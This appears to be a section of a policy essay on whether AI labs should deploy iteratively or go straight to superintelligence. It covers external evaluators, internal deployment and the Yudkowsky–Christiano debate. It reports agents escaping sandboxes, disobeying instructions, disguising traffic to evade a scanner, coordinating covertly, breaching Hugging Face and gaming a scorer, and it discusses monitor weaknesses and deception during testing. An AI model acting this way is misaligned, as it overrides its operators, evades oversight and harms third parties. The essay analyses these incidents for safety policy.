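Volume is the easiest of these to get without a public release, at least for agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of internal security tests in July 2026. A batch of that size can expose fairly rare faults, but all the agents worked on the same kind of task. Engineers who use a model to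 write code also won't find out how it treats people who want deeply personal advice, which OpenAI learned about from its sycophantic update.

Real attackers, such as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, are harder to replace. A restricted release keeps them out, so the developer learns little about them.

Outside testers' independence is limited by the agreements they work under. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in June 2026. It disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published (METR, 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. Tests on these terms can still show OpenAI what it has overlooked, but they give the public less assurance.

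Evaluators who work inside a company can find faults that no customer could, because customers never see the systems that monitor internal agents. In an exercise METR described in March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

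### A long-running model at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI let its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods. It had announced around May that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI limited and monitored the staff's use of the model, and saw behaviour that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

In one internal evaluation, the model took on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The contest's instructions were to submit entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, should have kept it from posting anything outside. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour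 finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its entry.

OpenAI soon closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. So an unreleased model had in effect published research that OpenAI could not take back.

In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted for the problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model disguised what it was sending and wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI pointed out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that checks one action at a time may approve all of them.

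OpenAI paused the model's internal use. It turned the failures into new evaluations and trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, something its models had done badly. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it and alert the user, and it made long sessions easier for users to inspect. It then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, though OpenAI gave no figures, and it judged all the missed ones minor. In one of these, the model tried without good reason to get into computing jobs that belonged to other employees. OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

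OpenAI counted this in favour of iterative deployment, but it is more direct evidence that a developer should try a model out on a small scale, watch it closely and be ready to stop. SSI could do all of this without a product or customers.

For OpenAI, staff use is the first of several stages, and each later stage brings in people with other purposes, whereas a straight-shot laboratory would go from its staff to everybody at once. AI researchers were also well placed to notice the failures in this case, because they happened in the researchers' own field and on their own computers. The same trial might not have revealed subtly bad medical advice.

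### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. On the same day, its investigators connected some of its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and at least some of those 198 were impossible.

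Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared internal system. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. The agents divided up the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July. They ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

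Most of the agents already had their flags, because they had worked out how to generate them without doing the tasks. But they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack was unnecessary.

The agents also influenced one another. One reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to go, which it treated as authorisation. Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed little of this.

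OpenAI used weaker safeguards in these tests than in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure on this test. OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The company estimates that the monitors it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

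Warning signs had appeared for weeks before the attack. An agent left a message for others during a training run on 12 May, and by late May a team at OpenAI had observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They closed the weaknesses they knew of and restarted the tests, and the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised these missed signals. OpenAI also found that complex forms of cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the model. Training then reinforced this cheating, which may have contributed to the attack.

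Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarms led it to investigate. Outsiders therefore noticed the failure of an unreleased model before its developer did.

The independent account also has limits. Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had six days on OpenAI's premises. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts to study and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they called often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted in the text. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's own investigation, the earlier incidents in training or the later compromise of OpenAI's systems. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected some of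 their drafting and redaction decisions.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It now monitors the reasoning of every model at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's capability in any training run or evaluation that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI delayed some training to make these changes. Cotra, writing for Planned Obsolescence in a personal capacity, agreed that the incident was a major warning shot and added that it might be the last.

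The incident poses a problem for the straight shot. A laboratory that sells nothing still has to train strong models and measure what they can do, and OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes while it was doing this. Such a laboratory would also have had no customers to develop safeguards for, and OpenAI found its customer safeguards very effective after the incident. A laboratory without release dates might have followed up the late May warnings more carefully, but OpenAI blamed poor escalation and did not mention deadlines. Claude models also broke into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, and Anthropic disclosed another case in September, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

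### Who oversees internal deployment

Outsiders usually test a model shortly before its release, when the developer's staff may already have been using it for months. METR raised this problem in a January 2025 post called *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, and argued that pre-deployment testing was not an adequate framework for managing AI risks.

Internal models have since become more important to the companies that build them. METR spent 11 weeks studying how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. Its November 2026 report identified three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these informal answers very weak evidence, according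 to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Based largely on benchmark scores, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI.

People outside the company could hardly have seen this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford's observation that the acceleration shows up only when one counts the internal models. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), which discusses what unreleased models could get away with inside AI companies, Rob Wiblin argued for testing such models, especially if AI may be doing AI research by 2028. A straight-shot laboratory would keep every model before the last out of public view.

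Companies' voluntary policies do not reliably fill the gap. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that a compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic does publish risk reports, and the one from February 2026 covered the danger of automated research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too small a sample and questions that were too coarse. It counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour that the company let an outsider examine its argument and publicly criticise it.

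Legislators could instead regulate internal use directly. The Frontier Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require larger developers to publish quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk from internal deployment and would subject the very largest to independent audits, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. In November Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or deploy them internally. He also suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic has begun to assess the risks of its internal training and use, but it plans to try a waiting period of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην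 εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

Rules of this kind would apply to a straight-shot laboratory, if it were large enough, long before it released anything, but they might not make it safe. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei has to assume that competent operation and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle this disagreement, because better monitoring would probably have stopped it, but a more capable model might evade that monitoring too.

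### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting independent evaluators and giving them access like that of employees. Prothom Alo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a great idea and wrote that "we will do the same". The two companies have kept these pledges to different degrees.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may dispute them in public without revealing the withheld information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports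 that these terms followed difficult negotiations, in which both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much redactions can matter. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR was completely free to reach its own conclusions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal, as Infobae reported. McCandlish acknowledged this drawback in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that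 the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR had warned about. He also noted that the study had begun well before the September pledge and was separate from it, so it is only indirect evidence of how the new arrangement will work.

OpenAI had already tried a version of the idea that summer, when METR and Redwood tested its monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that they had not verified this.

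On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a narrower task than the broad survey it had proposed.
- Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
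- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the access is nothing like an employee's. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled asking colleagues why the company was haggling over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised, and getting no good answer.

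Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack, where staff talk to one another. This is a serious omission after the Hugging Face incident, in which one team saw the early signs but the people who needed to know did not. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

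A straight-shot laboratory could invite the same evaluators, and would need them more. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, but anyone can also test the companies' public models and compare the results with their claims. If a laboratory released no models, outsiders would have to rely almost entirely on the evaluators' reports, which the laboratory might have redacted.

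## When trial and error works and when it fails

In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case for trial and error to Sutskever. Patel could not think of another kind of engineering in which people had made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs are much harder to find in Linux, the open-source operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Patel thought this was mainly because people had used these systems, noticed the failures and corrected them, and he wasn't sure why superhuman AI should be different.

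Sutskever did not dispute the comparison. He replied that even a straight shot would include a gradual release, and that plans differ only in what the developer releases first. But that difference matters a great deal if the first system released can fail in a way that nobody can correct.

### Aircraft and Linux

Learning from failure makes a technology safer when people can see the failures, recover and try again, and learn something about the next system from each failure, and when repairs spread faster than harm. Aircraft meet these conditions rather well, and Linux slightly less well. AI models meet some of them only while they are fairly weak.

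A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually work out the cause from the wreckage and the flight recorders. Some software bugs are just as obvious, but a security hole may do no visible damage until somebody exploits it. The Dirty COW flaw was in the Linux kernel for about nine years before developers fixed it in 2016. AI models have both obvious and hidden faults, and theirs can be even harder to detect because a model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

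The comparison is weakest on recovery. A plane crash can kill everyone on board, but the loss is limited to one aircraft, and the manufacturer, airlines and regulators can still ground the rest of the fleet. A bug in Linux can affect far more machines at once, though administrators can usually restore them. Patel's examples therefore cover only failures that leave people able to learn from them. His conclusion holds for superintelligence only if its worst failures are also of this kind, which his opponents deny.

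Failures are informative when the next system closely resembles the last. A new aircraft obeys the same physics as the old one, and a new version of Linux keeps most of the old code, so a repair stays in place unless someone removes it. Developers cannot copy a repair into a new AI model, because nobody wrote the faulty behaviour as a line of code. They have to train the new model to behave better and check the result. OpenAI did this with some success after its long-running model misbehaved, but calculator hacking returned in GPT-5.4, so such repairs do not always last.

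Aviation authorities grounded Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2019, after the second crash in five months. The response came too late for the second aircraft, but crashes happen one at a time, so the delay led to the loss of one more aircraft rather than a whole fleet. Software failures can spread much faster, because attackers can exploit the same flaw in every machine that has it. A hosted AI model has the same weakness, since all its users share one flawed model, but its developer can replace it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Nobody can replace every copy of an open-weight model, or of a model that has copied itself to other computers.

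### How the loop can break

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), alignment researcher John Wentworth starts from much the same observation as Patel but reaches a gloomier conclusion. Engineers in most fields try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. Wentworth thinks humanity would probably survive if this process worked for AI. He therefore argues that if AI does kill everyone, it will probably be because the process failed somewhere, and that people who want to reduce the risk should mostly work on those cases.

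Trial and error can fail in two well-known ways. Capabilities may jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right, or a model may behave well in order to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thinks more ordinary failures are at least as likely. He imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs but also make the software fail silently, so the executive can no longer see the remaining bugs. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, similarly removes the faults that the judges notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook.

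The sycophancy episode was a mild case of this, because users' ratings had rewarded flattery. Yet OpenAI discovered the fault within days, so a developer that trains on approval can still notice such faults if it also looks at other evidence. Wentworth's argument applies more strongly to long records of successful repair, because they include only the faults a developer was able to catch, which may reveal little about the ones that remain.

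Sometimes nobody knows what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, and people share the plans online before anyone realises that the design is easy to turn into a bomb. The AI could have warned them, but nobody asked. Asking AI systems what to worry about helps only if people can trust the answer or check it. Wentworth compares people in this position to a medieval lord who hears that a strange powder will explode. The lord knows too little chemistry to judge the claim, and testing it would mean mixing explosives in his own backyard.

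Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that took decades to show. He points out that a test would have had to run for decades on a large scale to reveal the problem, and that this is what happened. This example is a problem for both strategies. Wide use eventually revealed the harm, but only after a great many people had suffered it. A laboratory that kept the product to itself would have poisoned fewer people, but it would not have learned any more about the harm.

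Trial and error also needs a measure of success. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the difference between persuading a voter and helping him decide whom he should vote for. A campaign can try many messages and count the votes, but counting votes doesn't show whether the voter's choice will help create the society he wants. People know roughly what they want in most engineering, but working that out is part of the problem in alignment.

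Wentworth's argument is about where extra research would do the most good. It does not show that trial and error will fail, and it assumes that people will use the method competently wherever it can work. That assumption looks optimistic after the Hugging Face incident, which followed weeks of visible, recoverable failures.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that people can't learn from a failure that kills everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks that with a hundred years and unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work, as they usually do in science. He doesn't think building only weak systems would give them enough time,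 because he expects five more groups to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first group.

Yudkowsky accepts that developers can learn a lot from weaker systems, but doubts that enough of it will carry over to stronger ones. A developer cannot let a model take lethal actions and then mark them as wrong. All the training therefore has to happen while the model is too weak to do harm even if it is misaligned, and the good behaviour has to persist once the model is much more capable and has new options. Some problems may appear only at that stage, and others may come back after an early patch has suppressed them.

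Yudkowsky's main example is deception. At some level of capability, a model may begin to behave well in order to fool its developers. If we guess, knowing nothing else, that this problem appears about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems, then around half of them will appear after it, when developers can no longer trust good behaviour. The figure of one half is only a guess, but the argument does not depend on the exact share. Developers could try to provoke the later problems early, but Yudkowsky replies that they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked on the stronger system.

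Christiano, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but objects that Yudkowsky often confuses this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. He argues that researchers already have toy versions of alignment failures to work on, and can set themselves standards they do not yet meet for understanding how models work internally. They can also study deception in advance. If they never solve it, later problems hardly matter, and if they do, they can go on to study those problems.

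Christiano also disputes the size of the leap. Developers train models continuously as intelligence increases, so good behaviour does not have to transfer in one step from a weak model to a very strong one. He expects slightly less impressive systems to come before any AI that could overpower humanity with nanotechnology, because training selects against models that hide what they can do. By then, he thinks, those earlier systems will have either killed people in more boring ways or greatly advanced human research. OpenAI's description of a continuous world is similar.

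But Christiano is much less reassuring than OpenAI. He thinks AI is likely to go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition in years, possibly months, and that AI systems may well seize power abruptly. He also thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so experience will not force them to solve it until it is too late. This weakens the argument for learning from customers, who may be satisfied with a model whose most dangerous fault has not yet affected them.

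One intermediate position, suggested in the discussion of *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, is that progress may be gradual and predictable until AI can do research by itself, and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. The outcome would then depend on whether developers could stop just before the jump. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an October 2025 reply to Wentworth, starts with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and explores whether careful iteration could make it fully corrigible, meaning that it reliably accepts correction and shutdown. Its author nevertheless thinks that trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail.

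### What the objection means for a straight shot

These arguments do not support SSI's original plan, although they can seem to favour thinking hard and getting everything right in one go. A straight shot gives a developer fewer tries and still includes the critical one. Yudkowsky's examples of a dangerous system include one that gains unauthorised access to the internet and one that manipulates the people it communicates with. A system could do either before release, so a laboratory can cross his threshold without releasing anything. The Hugging Face incident showed on a small scale how a model can do harm from inside a test.

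MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction, developers should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that. This conclusion follows more naturally from Yudkowsky's premises than a straight shot does, since a straight-shot laboratory delays only the release.

A straight shot would make more sense if a laboratory could establish safety in advance, perhaps by theory. Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that turned out to work, but no laboratory has published anything like that.

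A straight-shot laboratory could instead test its methods on smaller systems, but then, like OpenAI, it needs lessons from weak systems to hold for strong ones. If Yudkowsky is right about the leap, these tests fail for the same reason as iterative deployment. If Christiano is right, they are useful, but so is experience with released models, which the laboratory has given up. The case for a straight shot then has to rest on some other advantage, such as freedom from commercial pressure or from a race, which later sections examine.

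### Two economic models

Economists have studied how quickly society should adopt a technology that may be harmful. Their answers depend heavily on whether people have to use the technology to discover the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. There is a probability μ that the new technology will at some point cause a disaster. In that case every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. For as long as nothing happens, people become more optimistic, and μ falls at the rate

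dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if one is coming. In their illustration, μ starts at 20% and λ is 5%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ is down to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

A sector should switch once its immediate gain outweighs the expected loss:

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

Here *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, *g*ₙ and *g*ₒ are the rates at which they improve, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλ is the current annual chance of a disaster, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket is what a trapped sector loses, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage (δ for each unit of quality) exceeds the new technology's output.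 Both are discounted at the rate ρ.

The best adoption path starts slowly and speeds up as people grow confident. In the illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. Adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster because the potential damage also grows faster, and a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. Acemoglu and Lensman also show that private firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. They urge caution about all these conclusions because the right parameter values for AI are highly uncertain.

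Waiting is beneficial in this model because λ does not depend on how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many potential misuses without widespread adoption. They add that early adoption might help people learn, or might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities to future work.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) presents a two-period model in which society learns whether a technology is harmful by using it. Adoption at a level *x*, between 0 and 1, yields a benefit of *bx*, and a harmful technology also does damage of *dx*. If the technology is harmful, a regulator discovers this during the first period with probability *x*, so the chance of discovery rises from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

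If the regulator can reverse adoption and both periods count equally, full adoption is worth

*b* − μ*d* + (1 − μ)*b*.

This is positive when μ is below 2*b*/(*d* + *b*). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula gives a plus.) Without learning, μ would have to be below *b*/*d*, which is lower. So a regulator may sensibly accept an expected loss in the first period in order to learn from it.

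If adoption is irreversible, a regulator who would otherwise have adopted the technology in full has a reason to hold back, while a more pessimistic one may allow a little use to learn from it. Gans also examines "lab learning", in which evidence arrives at a fixed rate regardless of how much the technology is used, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. Learning then never gives a regulator a reason to speed up adoption.

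The two papers differ mainly on a factual question whose answer varies by harm. Gans expects laboratory work to succeed where a system behaves much the same in the laboratory as in the world, and cites drugs and building codes. He expects it to miss harms that depend on how people respond, such as the wider effects of a social media algorithm. Emotional reliance on chatbots seems to be another such harm. A laboratory can measure an AI system's skill at hacking without releasing it, as long as the sandbox contains it. Covert misalignment fits neither model well, because the system may influence the evidence.

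Both papers also treat the technology as already existing. People may well learn more over time about a system that researchers can study, but they learn much less about a superintelligence that nobody has built.

Gans makes one suggestion somewhat favourable to SSI. He wants policymakers to support a variety of designs early, because if harm comes to light late, the dominant design may have advanced so far that switching to a safer one is impractical. Sutskever told Patel that SSI was doing something different from other laboratories. If its approach turned out to be safer, others might want to adopt it, but they would first have to know what it was.

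### A two-period example

Suppose fully releasing a system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 the system is bad, in which case each period of full release also does 100 in damage. Using it in period one reveals whether it is bad. Both periods count equally, and never releasing the system is worth 0.

| Policy | Period one | Period two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, with recall if the system is bad | 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −10 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | −2 |
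| Full release, with no recall possible | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| 10% release, with a tenth of the damage, then full release if the system is good | 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1 | 8 | +7 |
| 10% release that can do the full damage, with recall | 1 − 0.2 × 100 = −19 | 8 | −11 |
| No release in period one, with tests that reveal the truth with probability *r* | 0 | *r* × 8 | 8*r* |

The small release does best because it provides the same information as the full one at a tenth of the risk. This is the strongest argument for iterative deployment, and it depends on the small release being just as revealing. In Gans's model, a 10% release exposes a bad system only 10% of the time. If nothing goes wrong, the probability that the system is bad falls only from 20% to about 18%, which is still too high for a full release. The developer has lost 1 and learned almost nothing, so the policy is worth −1 instead of +7.

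More generally, let *s* be the probability that the small release exposes a bad system. The policy is then worth 18*s* − 11 or −1, whichever is greater, and it beats doing nothing only if *s* is above about 61%. For a common fault such as sycophancy, *s* would be well above that threshold, but it might not be for a fault that appears once in a million conversations and that few users report.

Waiting is better than the small release if the tests reveal the truth more than 87.5% of the time. The value of 8*r* assumes that the developer withholds the system whenever the tests are inconclusive. If it releases the system anyway, it loses 10 on average in those cases, and the policy is worth only 18*r* − 10, which is negative if *r* is below about 56%. So waiting is safe only if the developer's leaders and investors would accept never releasing the system.

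When even a small release can do the full damage, waiting becomes the better choice, however poor the tests are. The small release is now worth −11, or −31 if nobody can stop the damage in period two either. The table seems to favour a straight shot in this situation, which is the one Yudkowsky describes, but it leaves out any harm from testing. If a bad system could do the same damage from inside the laboratory, testing would carry an expected loss of 20, and the developer would end up at −12 even with perfect tests. The developer would do better not to build the system without some other way of knowing that it was safe, as MIRI advises.

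### Has progress been continuous?

Christiano and OpenAI expect each system to resemble the one before it. Results from 2026 support this for overall capability, but much less for particular skills.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. It reached 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The last increase works out at about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch had measured since 2024. Epoch found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but no single model scored far above the trend.

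Progress looks different over the same months on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar environments that people can solve without training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported that the best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and, on the same day, 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% is a particular problem for anyone who relies on gradual progress, because it came from changing the software around the model, without a new model.

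Both patterns can come from the same improvement. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time. This example shows how steady gains in reliability can produce a sudden gain in what a model can finish, though ARC-AGI-3 does not calculate its scores this way. Breaking into a company's network is also a long task that a few mistakes can ruin. A developer who watched only an overall index might have little warning before a model became able to do it.

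Steady progress helps people outside the laboratory only if somebody releases models along the way. If a company had released GPT-4 and then nothing until GPT-6 Astra, its users would have seen a single jump of 41 points, although its researchers would have seen every stage in between. The public would still have seen similar progress because rival companies were releasing models. A straight shot is therefore less abrupt for society while others deploy iteratively, unless the laboratory's system is very different from theirs.

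Above all, these scores measure what models can do when they try, rather than how they tend to behave. Models can become steadily more capable while their behaviour changes suddenly, because a new model has an option that earlier ones lacked or because a new training run rewarded something different. The persistence that got OpenAI's long-running model out of its sandbox would also have raised its score on almost any long task.

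## How society adapts to AI it can see and use

OpenAI also argues that releasing weaker AI systems prepares society for stronger ones, which it would do even if OpenAI learned nothing from its users. Sam Altman told TIME in May 2023 that society could cope with safe, incremental releases because people are "much smarter and savvier than a lot of the so-called experts think". A month earlier, OpenAI had written that first-hand use brought people into the debate about AI more effectively than if they had not used it. Sutskever now accepts part of this argument and has said that people must see powerful AI to understand it.

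The claim is that people encounter a new capability, revise what they expect of AI, and then build defences, write rules and change their habits, which leaves them readier for the next system. This process can fail at any step. Someone may use ChatGPT every day without wondering what its successors could do, a government may see a danger and take years to legislate, and a defence may work only against the system that prompted it.

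### How adaptation reduces harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability, given how far it has already spread. The paper traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and wider damage follows. Developers and regulators can act before the first two stages by not building the capability or by restricting access to it, and adaptation covers the other three.

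Suppose a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's employees into giving up their passwords. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example by keeping staff contact details private or threatening punishment. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, such as by training staff or letting very few of them open sensitive files. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in, for instance because the company planted false documents among the real ones.

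Society finds such measures by repeatedly assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to keep doing this "resilience". They expect this to be especially hard for AI, because the technology changes quickly and the route from use to harm is often indirect. Smoking harms people much more directly, and society still took decades to act after the consequences were widely understood.

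The cycle depends on information, and a developer without customers can supply only some of it. Such a developer can report how much computing power it uses and what its pre-deployment evaluations find, but not how the public uses its system or what goes wrong when they do. People can sometimes prepare without that knowledge. DARPA, the US military's research agency, invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. A straight-shot laboratory could encourage such preparation if it were unusually open about models that nobody outside it could use.

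### Adaptation buffers

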